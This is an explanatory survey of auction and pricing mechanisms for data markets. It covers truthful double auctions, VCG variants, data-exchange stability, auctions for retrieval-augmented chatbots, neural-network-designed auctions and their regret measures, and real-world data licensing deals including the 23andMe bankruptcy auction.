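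A small example shows how copying can cause this. Two sellers each have one buyer who can use only their dataset, and a third buyer can use either. All three buyers would pay up to 10. If each seller had a single unit, both would charge 10 and sell out. When copies cost nothing to make, each seller can also win the third buyer by charging slightly less than the other. Once the price has fallen to 5, two sales earn no more than one sale at 10, so a seller does better to return to 10 and sell only to its own buyer. The other then raises its price to just under 10, and the undercutting starts again.

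Prices work better when each copy has a cost, such as a loss of privacy that grows with every recipient. Rasouli and Jordan prove that if these costs simply add up, an owner who charges each recipient exactly the cost of serving it maximizes welfare. Suppose three buyers value a dataset at 10, 8 and 3, and the owner loses 2 with each copy. At a price of 2, all three buy, and welfare is 21 − 6 = 15. The owner only breaks even, although it could charge the buyers up to 10, 8 and 3 respectively without losing a sale. The result does not ensure that the owner reports its cost honestly. If only the owner knows that a copy costs 2, it can claim a cost of 3.

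### Groups of buyers who can share

Some scarcity returns when buyers compete. In *Double Auction for a Data Trading Market*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2019) designed a truthful double auction for buyers who prefer some datasets to others and whose interests conflict with one another.

An auctioneer can handle such conflicts by forming groups of buyers who don't compete with one another and treating each group as a single buyer. The members share one dataset and split its price. The auctioneer can then apply McAfee's rule to the groups.

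For example, two towns have two supermarkets each, and neither supermarket in a town wants a consumer survey that its rival also has. One group contains a supermarket from each town, with values of 10 and 8. A second group contains the other two, with values of 9 and 6. A fifth supermarket, with a value of 4, forms a group by itself. Three sellers with equally useful surveys ask 5, 8 and 14.

So that nobody pays more than they bid, the auctioneer sets each group's bid at its lowest member's bid times the number of members. The groups bid 16, 12 and 4. The first two trade at a price of (4 + 14)/2 = 9, so each of the four supermarkets pays 4.5 and two sellers receive 9 each. The supermarket with value 6 could have won with any bid above 4.5, and it would still have paid 4.5.

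Like McAfee's mechanism, an auction that groups buyers can fall short of maximum welfare because it has to keep bids honest. A group with values of 10 and 2 bids only 4, so it can't buy a survey from a seller who asks 5, although the two members together value it at 12. Grouping buyers with similar values would help, but the auctioneer can't use the bids to form the groups, because buyers would then bid to get into a cheaper one. If buyers also prefer particular datasets, the auctioneer can no longer put the sellers' asks in a single ranking and has to match groups with specific datasets.

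### False names

McAfee's mechanism is truthful for people who bid once, but a bidder with a second account can shift the price in their favor by using it on the other side of the market. In the first market above, the price of 5.5 was the average of a buyer's bid of 5 and a seller's ask of 6. The buyer with value 10 could open a second account, pose as a seller and ask 5.2. That account wouldn't sell anything, but its ask would replace the 6 in the formula and lower the price to 5.1. Similarly, a seller could pose as a buyer and bid 5.8, which would raise the price to 5.9.

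Such tricks don't always reduce welfare, though a designer can't count on bidders to lie in ways that help. In the second market, a fake ask of 9 would move the midpoint from 8.5 to 7. Both efficient trades would then take place at 7, and only the auctioneer would lose, because it would no longer keep 1.

In *Towards truthful auction for big data trading*, An, Yang and colleagues (2017) proposed a multi-round auction between data owners and data collectors. They proved that it is truthful, quick to compute and false-name-proof, meaning that nobody can gain by bidding from several accounts. They used experiments to measure the welfare it produced, but they don't list maximum welfare or budget balance among the properties they proved.

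A price fixed in advance also resists fake bids, as long as everyone willing to trade at that price can do so. If more sellers than buyers accept the price and the auctioneer chooses sellers by lottery, a seller with five accounts gets five chances to be chosen. Data has an advantage on the buyers' side, which never needs a lottery because every buyer can receive a copy.

### Paying with data quality

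Rasouli and Jordan's main mechanism is mixed-VCG, in which every participant can be a buyer and a seller at once. Rasouli and Jordan have in mind groups such as banks, which each hold records of past fraud and would detect more fraud with the others' records. Instead of matching units, an intermediary collects reports of values and costs, then works out the VCG sharing plan and payments.

If the payments would leave a deficit, the intermediary starts with the participant it owes most. It pays that participant less money and makes up the difference with better data, for instance by adding synthetic records. If the payments would leave a surplus, it starts with the participant who owes most, charges them less, and degrades their data by the same value. Each participant should end up with the same utility as under VCG, while the payments sum to zero.

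In an example with two banks, bank A's records are worth 10 to bank B, but sharing them costs A 6. Bank B's records are worth 2 to A, and sharing them costs B nothing. The exchange therefore creates 10 + 2 − 6 = 6 in welfare. The table is based on the assumption that the value of data rises in proportion to its quality.

| | B pays | A receives in money | Worth of the data A gets | A's utility | B's utility | Deficit |
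|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 4 | 10 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Mixed-VCG, honest reports | 4 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Mixed-VCG, A reports 1 instead of 2 | 5 | 5 | 12 | 11 | 5 | 0 |

#### Where the missing money comes from

The second row appears to achieve voluntary, efficient trade with no deficit, which the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem rules out only when there is no outside subsidy. Here the intermediary provides a subsidy by giving A an improvement worth 6, the whole gain from the exchange. Rasouli and Jordan assume that this costs the intermediary nothing.

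If improving data were free, the plan with the highest welfare would have given both banks the best possible data from the start, and the intermediary would have had nothing left to pay with. Rasouli and Jordan avoid this by calculating the maximum only over plans that leave the data unchanged. If improvements do cost money, the deficit has only moved from the payments to the intermediary's own expenses. An intermediary also can't rely on profits from some trades to cover losses on others, because the theorem, as stated in *Approximating Gains from Trade in Two-sided Markets* (2017), applies even if the budget only has to balance on average.

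Rasouli and Jordan state in their proposition that mixed-VCG achieves the same total welfare as VCG, but the last line of their proof correctly gives its welfare as VCG's welfare minus VCG's budget surplus. The intermediary destroys data quality worth 6 when the surplus is 6, and creates that much from nothing when there is a deficit of 6. Destroying quality is unnecessary if weak budget balance is enough, because the intermediary could keep the money.

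#### Why honesty is not safe

The third row of the table shows a gap in the proof of truthfulness. The intermediary has to improve the data A receives until the improvement is worth what it owes A, but it knows the data's value to A only from A's report. If A reports that B's records are worth 1 to it instead of 2, VCG's deficit is 5. A then gets 5 in money and is owed another 5 in data. At A's reported value, this requires data six times as good as the original. That data is actually worth 12 to A, so A's utility rises from 6 to 11.

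Under VCG, A would have gained nothing from this lie. Rasouli and Jordan's proof assumes that mixed-VCG gives each participant exactly its VCG utility. For a participant who lies, this is true only if the intermediary already knows how much that participant values an improvement in quality. Replacing money with quality therefore keeps participants honest only if the amount of money each one would trade for better quality is public.

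#### Surpluses and starting noise

Whether VCG runs a surplus or a deficit here depends on how it treats the data of a participant who stays out. Rasouli and Jordan's formula compares the others' welfare with the most they could get from any sharing plan, including plans that use the absent participant's data. If a buyer values the data at 10 and providing it costs the seller 6, the buyer owes 6 and the seller receives nothing, because the formula assumes the buyer could have had the data anyway. To remove the surplus, the intermediary cancels the buyer's payment and degrades the data until it is worth only 4 to the buyer. The seller still bears the cost of 6, so total welfare is 2 lower than with no trade, and the seller would refuse to take part. The usual version of VCG excludes the data of anyone who stays out, which protects the seller but brings back the deficit.

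The variant that starts with noise in everyone's data doesn't need free improvements, but the noise can prevent the trade it is meant to finance. If the noise removed 60% of the value of both banks' records, the exchange would be worth 4.8 but cost 6, so it wouldn't go ahead.

All versions also assume that changing the quality of one participant's data affects nobody else. This assumption fails when two banks compete for the same customers, since better data for one hurts the other. It also fails when an owner's loss of privacy depends on how precise a copy of the data the intermediary passes on.

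### An impossibility result for data markets

The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem concerns a single indivisible object. In the data markets that Fan and colleagues study, a buyer can take more or less data from each seller, or a noisier or cleaner model. They prove that even with this flexibility, no mechanism can be truthful in dominant strategies, individually rational, weakly budget balanced and efficient if buyers' values and sellers' costs are both private.

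The reasoning starts from Holmstrom's theorem, which allows only VCG payments plus fees that don't depend on the payer's own report. A buyer with no use for the data would refuse to pay such a fee, so the buyer's fee can't be positive, whatever the seller reports. Likewise, the seller's fee can't be positive, because a seller whose cost is too high to trade would refuse to pay it. If the buyer values the data at 10 and the seller's cost is 6, the buyer therefore pays at most 6 and the seller receives at least 10. The result requires private information on both sides. *The Price is Right?*, for instance, proposes a truthful pricing rule for a marketplace in which only the sellers' costs are private.

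Fan and colleagues add that any mechanism with the other three properties can be arbitrarily inefficient. Their proof of this is weaker. It shows that VCG-type payments would have to be zero, so nobody would trade, and then compares no trade with the best outcome. But a mechanism that gives up efficiency doesn't have to use VCG-type payments. If bad forecasts cost a buyer 10 and the seller's data would eliminate that cost, a fixed price of 5 is truthful, voluntary and balanced, and the sale goes ahead.

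The claim is still true of fixed prices in the worst case. If the forecasts cost the buyer only 4.90 and the data costs the seller nothing to supply, the same price of 5 prevents the sale, and the whole gain from trade is lost. An operator with some idea of likely values would do much better on average, and a market with many traders gives the operator more information, as McAfee's mechanism shows. Fan and colleagues therefore ask whether a similar guarantee is possible for data if values and costs have enough structure. They also cite 2021 work by Dütting and colleagues, whose truthful mechanism is approximately efficient and needs only one sample from the distribution of sellers' costs. However, each seller in that work has a single unit to sell.

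The theorem appears in the April 2025 version of the paper, *From Fairness to Truthfulness*. Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy later retitled the work *Do Data Valuations Make Good Data Prices?* The later abstract doesn't mention an impossibility, but it reports a condition under which buyers and sellers are both satisfied and the market is efficient, and adds an example about paying authors whose texts a language model retrieves. Such a condition is compatible with the theorem, which only rules out a mechanism that works in every case.

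### Trading data for data

Participants can also trade data without money. Hospitals may not be allowed to sell patient data, and a bank may be unable to put a price on records of a rare type of fraud, but both can swap data with their peers. A market without payments can't run a deficit, and anyone can refuse a swap. But an exchange may not last, because some of its members may leave to form a better one.

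Rasouli and Jordan call an exchange stable if no group can rearrange its swaps to make at least one member better off and none worse off. They find one with a procedure called ordered match. The participant whose data is most in demand goes first and proposes a swap to each of the others in turn, from the most to the least desirable. A swap takes place if neither side would be worse off. The second participant then does the same with those below it, and so on down the list. With 100 participants, this takes at most 4,950 proposals.

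For example, three hospitals might hold 100,000, 50,000 and 10,000 records. Each values every 1,000 extra records at 1, and loses 20 in privacy with each swap. The two larger hospitals swap, for a net gain of 30 to the largest and 80 to the other. Neither wants to swap with the smallest, whose records are worth only 10 to them, less than the privacy loss. The result is stable, but the smallest hospital would have gained 80 from a swap with the largest, which would have lost only 10. If payments were allowed, the smallest could have paid the largest 40, and both would have been better off.

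The procedure requires that all participants rank one another's data in the same order, and that if one partner isn't worth adding, no group of equally or less desirable partners is worth adding either. Without these two conditions, there may be no stable exchange. Rasouli and Jordan also assume that everyone hands over real and complete data, perhaps because an auditor checks it.

#### Getting as much as one gives

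*On the Theoretical Foundations of Data Exchange Economies* (Akrami, Garg and colleagues, 2024) allows participants to share part of a dataset and adds a fairness condition called reciprocity. This requires each participant to benefit at least as much as they contribute to everyone's benefits, as measured by a rule such as the Shapley value. The contributions add up to the total benefit, so one participant can get more than they contribute only if another gets less. Reciprocity therefore means that everyone gets exactly what they contribute.

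Here an exchange is stable if no group could make all its members strictly better off on its own, even by an unfair division. Reciprocity and stability are each easy to achieve alone. An exchange is reciprocal if nobody shares anything, and it is stable if everybody shares everything, because nobody can get any more. Akrami and colleagues prove that an exchange that is both reciprocal and stable always exists, provided that more data never hurts and that small changes in the data have small effects.

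Suppose firm A's full dataset is worth 10 to firm B, and firm B's is worth 4 to firm A. If value is proportional to the amount of data, then in the fair and stable exchange B shares everything and A shares 40%. Each firm gains 4, for a total of 8. Full sharing by both firms would have produced 14 at no extra cost, so reciprocity reduces the total gain by 6 in this example.

Their existence proof doesn't provide a fast way to find such an exchange. Akrami and colleagues offer a search procedure that finds something close to one when one participant's data never makes another's more valuable. They also assume a trusted server that can work out how much any combination of data would help any participant. Participants don't have to report values, so the model doesn't address whether they would report them honestly.

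#### Exchange between competitors

Firms that compete for the same customers often have the most useful data for one another, but a firm can lose business by improving a rival's model. Tang, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026) study this conflict in *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets*. A group of firms considering leaving an exchange must expect the worst case, in which all the firms outside the group share all their data with each other.

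If all customers choose the most accurate firm, and firms that tie for first place split the market, a stable exchange always exists, but it may exclude some firms. Suppose three firms have equal amounts of data, and their accuracy depends only on how much data they have. If all three share everything, each gets a third of the market. If two share only with each other, they get half each and the third gets nothing. This second arrangement is stable, but customers get predictions based on two datasets instead of three.

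The outcome is less settled if customers respond gradually to differences in accuracy. Suppose each firm's market share is proportional to the amount of data it has. If firms A and B share their data and exclude C, A and B have 40% of the market each and C has 20%. C can offer A all its data for only a tenth of A's, provided that A stops sharing with B. Both would accept, because A's share would rise to about 49% and C's to 27%. B, left with 24%, can then outbid A by offering C all its data for half of C's, which would raise B's share to 33% and C's to 44%.

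Tang and colleagues prove that markets of this kind may have no stable exchange, even an approximately stable one. A firm that receives only a little data still gains some customers, so it may accept a very unequal deal, and such deals keep breaking up existing groups. By contrast, when every customer chooses the best firm, a small improvement that leaves a firm in second place is worth nothing. A stable exchange does exist if the members of each group divide their combined revenue equally, because an unequal swap then loses its advantage. However, this brings money back into a market designed to work without it, and competitors must agree to share their profits.

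Even when a stable exchange exists, finding it may take too long in the worst case. Tang and colleagues tested a simple search procedure for markets in which all customers choose the most accurate firm. On Californian housing data divided between simulated firms, the procedure found a stable exchange every time, in less than 0.015 seconds. On randomly generated markets, it succeeded 89% of the time.

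## Approximate guarantees: auctions of many datasets and auctions designed by neural networks

Designers of data auctions sometimes have to settle for approximations because an exact solution would take too long to compute. There are about 3.5 billion ways to divide 20 items among three buyers, and the number triples with each extra item. The best auction may also be unknown. Myerson's method maximises revenue for a seller with one good, but there is no general method for several goods.

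### An auction of articles for chatbots

Chatbots often answer questions by drawing on relevant documents they look up, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. In *Data Auctions for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Han, Esmaeili and colleagues (2025) design an auction for a seller whose documents several chatbot companies want for this purpose. Each document goes to at most one company, so the seller can trace a leak, and companies may pay more for documents their competitors lack.

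In the model, a document covers itself and any others similar enough for it to replace. Buyer i's value for a set of documents D is

vᵢ(D) = θᵢ · Cᵢ(D),

where Cᵢ(D) is the share of the archive that D covers, weighted by how much each document matters to the buyer, and θᵢ is what full coverage is worth. Han and colleagues assume that the seller can work out the weights and the required similarity by studying each company's product, so only θᵢ is private.

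Suppose an archive holds three equally important articles, A, B and C. B is similar to both of the others, but A and C are not similar to each other. A buyer who gets only B covers the whole archive, while one who gets only A covers 2/3 of it. If a buyer already has A, adding B increases coverage by only 1/3. Returns diminish because the documents a buyer already has may overlap with a new one.

Finding the best allocation would be trivial if the seller could give every buyer a copy of every document. Han and colleagues prove that it becomes NP-hard when each document can have only one buyer, even with two buyers. Their value formula includes no benefit from exclusivity, so within the model the restriction only lowers welfare, but it creates the competition that a seller needs to earn anything under VCG.

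### Why VCG fails with an approximate allocation

A simple shortcut assigns each document in turn to the buyer who would gain most from it. Suppose three buyers value full coverage of the archive above at 15, 12 and 9. This greedy rule gives A to buyer 1, B to buyer 2 and C to buyer 3, for a total value of 28. The maximum is 29, which requires giving B to buyer 1 and A to buyer 2.

Adding VCG payments to a greedy rule can reward lying, as in the auction for competing firms. In this example, the rule would give the other two buyers full coverage, worth 21, if buyer 1 were absent, so buyer 1 pays 21 minus the value they get when buyer 1 takes part.

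| Buyer 1's bid | Who gets A, B and C | Value to buyer 1 | Value to the others | Buyer 1 pays | Buyer 1's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (honest) | Buyers 1, 2 and 3 | 10 | 18 | 3 | 7 |
| 11 | Buyers 2, 1 and 3 | 15 | 14 | 7 | 8 |

VCG payments make every buyer want the allocation with the highest total value. The greedy rule chooses an allocation whose total value is 1 lower, and buyer 1 can make the rule choose the highest-value allocation by bidding 11.

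Critical-value pricing solved the problem for competing firms, but no payment rule can solve it here, because buyer 1 gets less coverage with the higher bid. Han and colleagues use a similar example to show that the greedy rule has this flaw.

### Solving an easier problem exactly

Han and colleagues start by pretending that the seller can split documents into fractions. This turns the allocation into a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly. The seller then treats the fractions as probabilities, so a buyer assigned 40% of a document has a 40% chance of getting it.

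This step loses some coverage. Suppose any of ten documents would cover a topic, and the program assigns a buyer a tenth of each. The program counts the topic as fully covered, but the buyer gets at least one of the documents only 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Han and colleagues prove that expected coverage is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the coverage the program counted. Expected welfare is therefore at least 63% of the maximum.

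This version still isn't truthful, because a higher bid can reduce a buyer's expected coverage. In an example with two buyers and three documents, any one document gives full coverage. If buyer 1 bids low, the program may assign it one whole document, which guarantees full coverage. If it bids high, the program may assign each buyer half of every document. The program treats these solutions as equally good, but the second gives buyer 1 a one-in-eight chance of getting nothing.

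The promised coverage, however, never falls as a buyer's bid rises, because the program is solved exactly. Han and colleagues therefore add a step they call "data burning", in which the seller sometimes withholds all of a buyer's documents, just often enough to make expected coverage exactly 63% of the promised coverage. In the example, buyer 1 keeps its documents 63% of the time after the low bid and 72% of the time after the high one, so its expected coverage is the same after either bid. The seller then sets the payments using a version of Myerson's formula.

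Honest bidding now maximises a buyer's expected utility whatever the others bid, and no honest buyer is worse off on average for taking part. But the payment is fixed in advance, so a buyer may pay and get nothing. Charging in proportion to the coverage delivered would avoid this without changing the average payment.

Han and colleagues tested the allocation rules on 50 random markets for each of three collections. The table shows average welfare as a share of the linear program's optimum, which is at least as high as the true maximum.

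| | Synthetic data | Newsgroup posts | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items for sale | 5 | 11,314 | 50,000 |
| Buyers | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Greedy rule | 99.5% | 99.1% | 98.7% |
| Linear program without burning | 99.2% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| Linear program with burning | 63.2% | 63.3% | 63.2% |

They say that making the auction truthful causes no further loss, which is correct for the worst-case guarantee. In these markets, however, burning destroyed more than a third of the welfare. A typical buyer of newsgroup posts would have paid and received nothing about 36% of the time.

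A seller could probably discard much less coverage. The auction stays truthful as long as the scaling factor doesn't depend on the bids, so the seller could calculate in advance what share of the promised coverage it can always deliver. With three buyers and ten possible bids each, it would have to check 1,000 combinations. If the lowest share among them were 90%, it could scale by 90% instead of 63%.

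The experiments used randomly generated values and measured welfare and running time. They didn't test a chatbot's answers to questions, so they don't show how well coverage measures what documents are worth. Han and colleagues prove that the seller can get at least 63% of the maximum revenue by replacing bids with virtual values, which requires knowing the distribution of each buyer's θᵢ.

### Bundles and hidden bids

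In *Data Trading Combination Auction Mechanism based on the exponential mechanism*, Chen, Xu and Mi (2024) relax the requirement of truthfulness. In their auction, buyers state how many copies of each dataset they want and how much they would pay per copy. The main concern is privacy, because a dishonest seller who learns the bids could hire someone to push up the price.

The platform draws many price lists at random. For each list, it finds the buyers whose total bid covers the total price of their order, then serves them in random order while copies last. If a list earns revenue R, the platform chooses it with probability proportional to

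exp(εR/(2Δ)),

where Δ is the most that one buyer's bid can change the revenue. With ε = 1 and Δ = 10, a list that earns 300 is about 2.7 times as likely to win as one that earns 280.

One bid can change the probability of any list by a factor of at most e^ε, which protects the bids and also limits the reward for lying. If honesty were the best strategy for every fixed list, a lie could raise a buyer's expected utility by at most 22% with ε = 0.2 and 172% with ε = 1. Chen and colleagues say their auction is approximately truthful but don't prove it, and this argument doesn't cover lies about which datasets a buyer wants. Suppose a buyer values two datasets at 10 and 2, and each costs 5. If it orders both, it gains 12 − 10 = 2. If it hides its interest in the second, it gains 10 − 5 = 5.

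In simulations with 100 buyers, the auction earned more than choosing a price list at random. When Chen and colleagues varied the number of copies, revenue peaked at nearly 300,000, compared with about 200,000 for random choice. This is a weak comparison because any rule that takes revenue into account should beat one that ignores it. The auction also came closer to the best list's revenue as ε rose from 0.2 to 1. By the paper's definition, a higher ε means less privacy, although Chen and colleagues describe the rise as an increase in privacy.

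The design also offers no welfare guarantee, unlike Han and colleagues' auction. And it lets buyers order several copies of the same dataset, although one is normally enough.

### Training a network to find an auction

Finding the best way to sell several goods is harder than finding the best price for each, because selling them together can earn more. Suppose one buyer values each of two datasets at either 10 or 20, with equal probability and independently. The best separate prices earn an average of 10 per dataset, or 20 in total. Selling the two only as a bundle for 30 earns an average of 22.50, because there is a 75% chance that the buyer values the pair at 30 or more. With more datasets and more buyers, theorists have found the auction that earns the most only in special cases.

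*Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (Dütting et al., 2017) proposed RegretNet, a method that searches for good auctions by training two neural networks. One computes the allocation from the bids, and the other computes the payments. The payment network charges each bidder a fraction, between 0 and 1, of the value that bidder reported for its allocation. Honest bidders therefore never pay more than their value, so individual rationality holds exactly.

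Truthfulness doesn't follow from the design, so training has to encourage it. A bidder's incentive regret is the most it could gain by lying while everyone else is honest:

rgtᵢ(v) = max_b uᵢ(b, v₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(vᵢ, v₋ᵢ).

Suppose a rule sells a dataset to anyone who bids at least 4 and charges 60% of the bid. A buyer with value 10 gains 4 by bidding honestly and 7.60 by bidding 4, so its regret is 3.60.

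Training uses bidders' values drawn from a known distribution or past data. For each set of values, the computer searches for profitable lies by repeatedly adjusting a false bid in whichever direction raises the bidder's utility. It then changes the networks to increase

revenue − Σ (λᵢ·rgtᵢ + ½ρ·rgtᵢ²),

where rgtᵢ now stands for the average over the samples. The penalties λᵢ and ρ increase during training. *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (2022) notes that their starting values affect the balance between revenue and regret, so the designer has to choose how much of one to give up for the other.

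Dütting and colleagues found auctions close to the optimum in essentially all the cases where theorists already knew it. Some of the learned auctions earned slightly more than the best truthful auction, which was possible only because they weren't exactly truthful.

### Selling information

In *Data Market Design through Deep Learning*, Ravindranath, Jiang and Parkes apply this approach to a seller who knows the true state of the world and sells hints about it. With one buyer, the network learns a menu of hints and prices, and the buyer picks the option that is best for it. Since the buyer can't gain by lying and is free to buy nothing, truthfulness and individual rationality hold exactly, and there is no need to measure regret.

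For example, suppose a buyer earns 1 for correctly guessing which of two states is true. The buyer believes the first state has probability θ, and the seller knows only that θ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A buyer with θ = 0.7 would guess correctly 70% of the time without help, so learning the true state is worth 0.30 to it. The best menu reveals the true state for a price of 0.25, and the network found exactly this menu.

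When the payoff for being right was also private and spread evenly between 0 and 1, there was no known solution to compare with the network's. The network offered only the full answer, at 0.14. That is close to the best price for the full answer alone, about 0.142, but a menu with partial hints might still earn more.

With several buyers, the networks produce a recommendation and a payment for each. Regret must now include what a buyer could gain by misreporting and then disobeying the recommendation. Ravindranath and colleagues compared their results with the optimum that Bonatti and colleagues had found for two competing merchants, and the recommendations and revenue were nearly the same.

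They also used the networks to guess the solution to an unsolved problem, then proved the guess right. This version of the problem requires honesty and obedience to be best for each buyer whatever the other buyers' values, as long as the others are honest and obedient. Suppose each of two buyers loses half its value when the other is right, and values are spread evenly between 0 and 10. A buyer should get the right answer if its virtual value is at least half of the other's. With values of 8 and 9, the virtual values are 6 and 8, so both buyers get it. With values of 6 and 9, the virtual values are 2 and 8, so only the second buyer does. The proof shows that this auction is exactly truthful in this sense, so nobody has to rely on measured regret.

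For larger problems without such a proof, Ravindranath and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how small regret must be before buyers will follow the intended strategy, or whether an exactly truthful design exists close to a given learned one.

### Buying privacy to train models

*FL-Market* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2021) uses neural networks to buy privacy for federated learning. Data owners add noise to their model updates before sending them, so even the broker never sees the originals. Each owner reports how much a given loss of privacy would cost, the largest loss ε it will accept, and how much data it has. The broker then decides how much privacy to buy from each owner within the buyer's budget.

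The aim is to make the combined update as accurate as possible. The broker gives less weight to noisier updates, but leaving some owners out can bias the result. It finds the best weights by solving an optimisation problem whose solution has no known formula, so the best auction is hard to derive mathematically.

Ordinary RegretNet suits this task badly because it randomly buys either all of an owner's privacy limit or none of it. If it buys from each of ten owners with probability 30%, it buys nothing about 3% of the time. Zheng and colleagues instead divide each limit into eight steps and have the network choose one deterministically. The payment network divides the budget into shares, so it can never overspend, but truthfulness and individual rationality are only goals in training.

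They measure regret relative to the cost of the privacy an owner gives up, so a regret of 0.05 means an owner could gain 5% of that cost by lying. They trained the auctions on 102,400 simulated sets of bids, with ten owners in each auction and four families of cost functions. Compared with ordinary RegretNet, their design had lower regret and produced more accurate models for classifying network traffic.

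In *Privacy as Commodity*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) aim to handle more sellers with a design called MFG-RegretNet. It gives the networks the average bid as an extra input and trains the payments to match what a typical seller would expect when facing others drawn from the same population. They compared it with six other methods, including VCG and PAC, a rule with the same formula as Ghosh and Roth's FairQuery.

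MFG-RegretNet had the lowest average regret of the learned auctions, while PAC and VCG had almost none. Sun and colleagues also credit it with the highest revenue and welfare, but their definitions are unusual. "Revenue" is what the buyer pays sellers, and "welfare" is that payment minus the sellers' privacy costs, which leaves out the buyer. The table shows their results for a budget of 50, with privacy cost calculated from revenue and welfare. The last column is the resulting models' accuracy at recognising handwritten digits.

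| Method | Buyer pays | Sellers gain | Sellers' privacy cost | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAC | 8.2 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 92.6% |
| RegretNet | 49.2 | 36.5 | 12.8 | 92.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues' design | 49.4 | 36.6 | 12.8 | 92.9% |
| MFG-RegretNet | 50.0 | 37.2 | 12.8 | 92.4% |

The three learned auctions impose almost the same privacy cost, so sellers gain more under MFG-RegretNet only because the buyer pays more. A buyer would probably prefer PAC, which achieved similar accuracy for about a sixth of the money and whose design gives sellers no reason to misreport their privacy costs. With 500 sellers, MFG-RegretNet ran about 90 to 100 times faster than the slower methods, but those took only about 0.15 seconds per round.

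Its payment rule also gives sellers a reason to exaggerate their bids, because it pays them a learned fraction of what they bid, so a higher bid can raise the payment. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the regret penalty to counteract it. They also say that the rule ensures individual rationality because payments can't be negative. The original RegretNet protects buyers by charging them a fraction of their bids, but sellers who are paid a fraction of their bids may not cover their costs.

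### What a low measured regret shows

As *ProportionNet* (2020) explains, a learned auction is truthful only if its expected regret is exactly zero. Even so, if true regret averages 0.01, at most one bidder in a hundred can gain 1 or more by lying. That bidder's gain could be large, however, and the bidder may be able to recognise the opportunity.

The measured regret can also be too low, because it counts only the lies that the search found. Suppose an auction charges 6 for any bid of 5 or more and sells nothing for lower bids, except that it charges 2 for bids between 3.0 and 3.1. A buyer with value 10 gains 4 by bidding honestly and 8 by bidding 3.05, so its regret is 4. A search that adjusts bids gradually stays where it starts, because nearby bids give the same utility. If it starts at a random bid between 0 and 10, it has a 1% chance of finding the profitable lie. A neural network's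 output usually changes more smoothly than this, but it can have narrow gaps of the same kind.

Sun and colleagues' search for profitable lies takes 25 steps with a step size of 0.01. If utility changes by at most 1 for each unit of the bid, the search can move at most 0.25 from its starting point, whereas the privacy limits in their simulations range up to 5. A lower score could therefore mean that profitable lies are harder to find rather than less profitable. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (2026) examines the difference between the two measures.

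Even a perfect search would cover only bidders like those in the samples. None of Zheng and colleagues' four cost families includes an owner who doesn't mind any loss of privacy up to ε = 0.3 but would demand a very high payment for more. Such an owner's regret could be large without affecting the average. Regret is also calculated as if everyone else were honest. If several owners learn to exaggerate, the bids no longer resemble the training data, and the measured regret no longer applies to any of them.

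A stronger check is to search all possible bids mathematically. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) did this with mixed-integer programming, an exact optimisation method, and verified that every RegretNet auction in its results was truthful. Verification took 21 to 100 minutes for one set of ten learned auctions. The paper also suggests that RegretNet may need much more training with three or more bidders, and markets for data could have hundreds.

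## How data is sold in practice

Commercial sellers mostly post a price for their data or negotiate one with each buyer. They rarely publish what they charge, but researchers have collected evidence on online marketplaces for business data and on licences for training AI models. One large auction, the 2025 sale of the genetic-testing company 23andMe, also left a detailed public record because it took place in a bankruptcy court.

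### Subscriptions and price lists

In *Data sales and data dilution*, Liu, Ma and Veldkamp (2025) studied 3,206 products on Datarade, a marketplace where data companies advertise to business customers. Typical products are company records, lists of business contacts and location data. Sellers offered a monthly or yearly licence for 81% of the products and a one-off purchase for 64%. About half came with both options.

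Liu and colleagues do not include auctions among the payment methods they describe, and few listings show a price. Buyers presumably have to ask for a quote, which lets sellers charge different customers different amounts.

Some sellers charge by usage instead. *Revenue-Optimal Pricing for Budget-Constrained Buyers in Data Markets* cites Snowflake Marketplace, where providers can charge per query or per row, and Bright Data, which charges per thousand records. A buyer who needs 50,000 records out of a million can then pay for only those. *Equilibrium and Learning in Fixed-Price Data Markets with Externality* (2023), an earlier version of Hossain and Chen's work on competing buyers, also starts from fixed prices.

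### Licences for AI training data

AI developers usually negotiate with one data owner at a time. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) collects deals from 2020 to 2025, using public announcements, company filings and press reports. The table shows some of the prices.

| Data | Price |
|---|---|
| HarperCollins books | $5,000 per title |
| Independent music | €0.30 to €2 per track |
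| Video footage | $1 to $4 per minute |
| News Corp's content, licensed to OpenAI | More than $250 million over five years |
| Reddit's content, licensed to Google | $60 million a year |
| Dotdash Meredith's content, licensed to OpenAI | $16 million a year |

Developers also commission data that doesn't exist yet, typically by paying experts an hourly rate plus a fee to the platform that recruits them. None of the pricing methods that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas identify is an auction. But most deals stay private, so some owners may have invited competing bids that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas didn't record.

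The headline prices are hard to compare. News Corp receives part of its payment as credits for OpenAI's services, which are worth less to a company that wouldn't otherwise have bought them. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026) adds that several deals are in litigation, so what a developer pays may partly reflect the risk of losing in court.

The people who created the data often get nothing. Of the 24 major deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined, only seven pay the original creators. HarperCollins splits its fee equally with authors, who get $2,500 per book, and journalists at *Le Monde* get 25% of the revenue from its deal. In the other paper's list of 73 deals, only six mention sharing revenue with contributors. That paper points out that creators with no further stake in the data have no financial reason to help maintain its quality or watch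 for misuse.

### The auction of 23andMe

23andMe, which sold DNA tests to consumers, filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. Its database covered about 13 million customers, more than 80% of whom had agreed to take part in medical research. According to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), seven bidders took part in a three-day auction of substantially all the company's assets.

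| Date in 2025 | Event | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| May 14 | Opening bid | $52 million |
| May 16 | Regeneron, a drug company, wins the auction | $256 million |
| May 16 | TTAM Research Institute becomes the backup bidder | $146 million |
| After the auction | TTAM makes a new offer | $305 million |
| June 13 | Regeneron does not bid again, and TTAM wins | $305 million |

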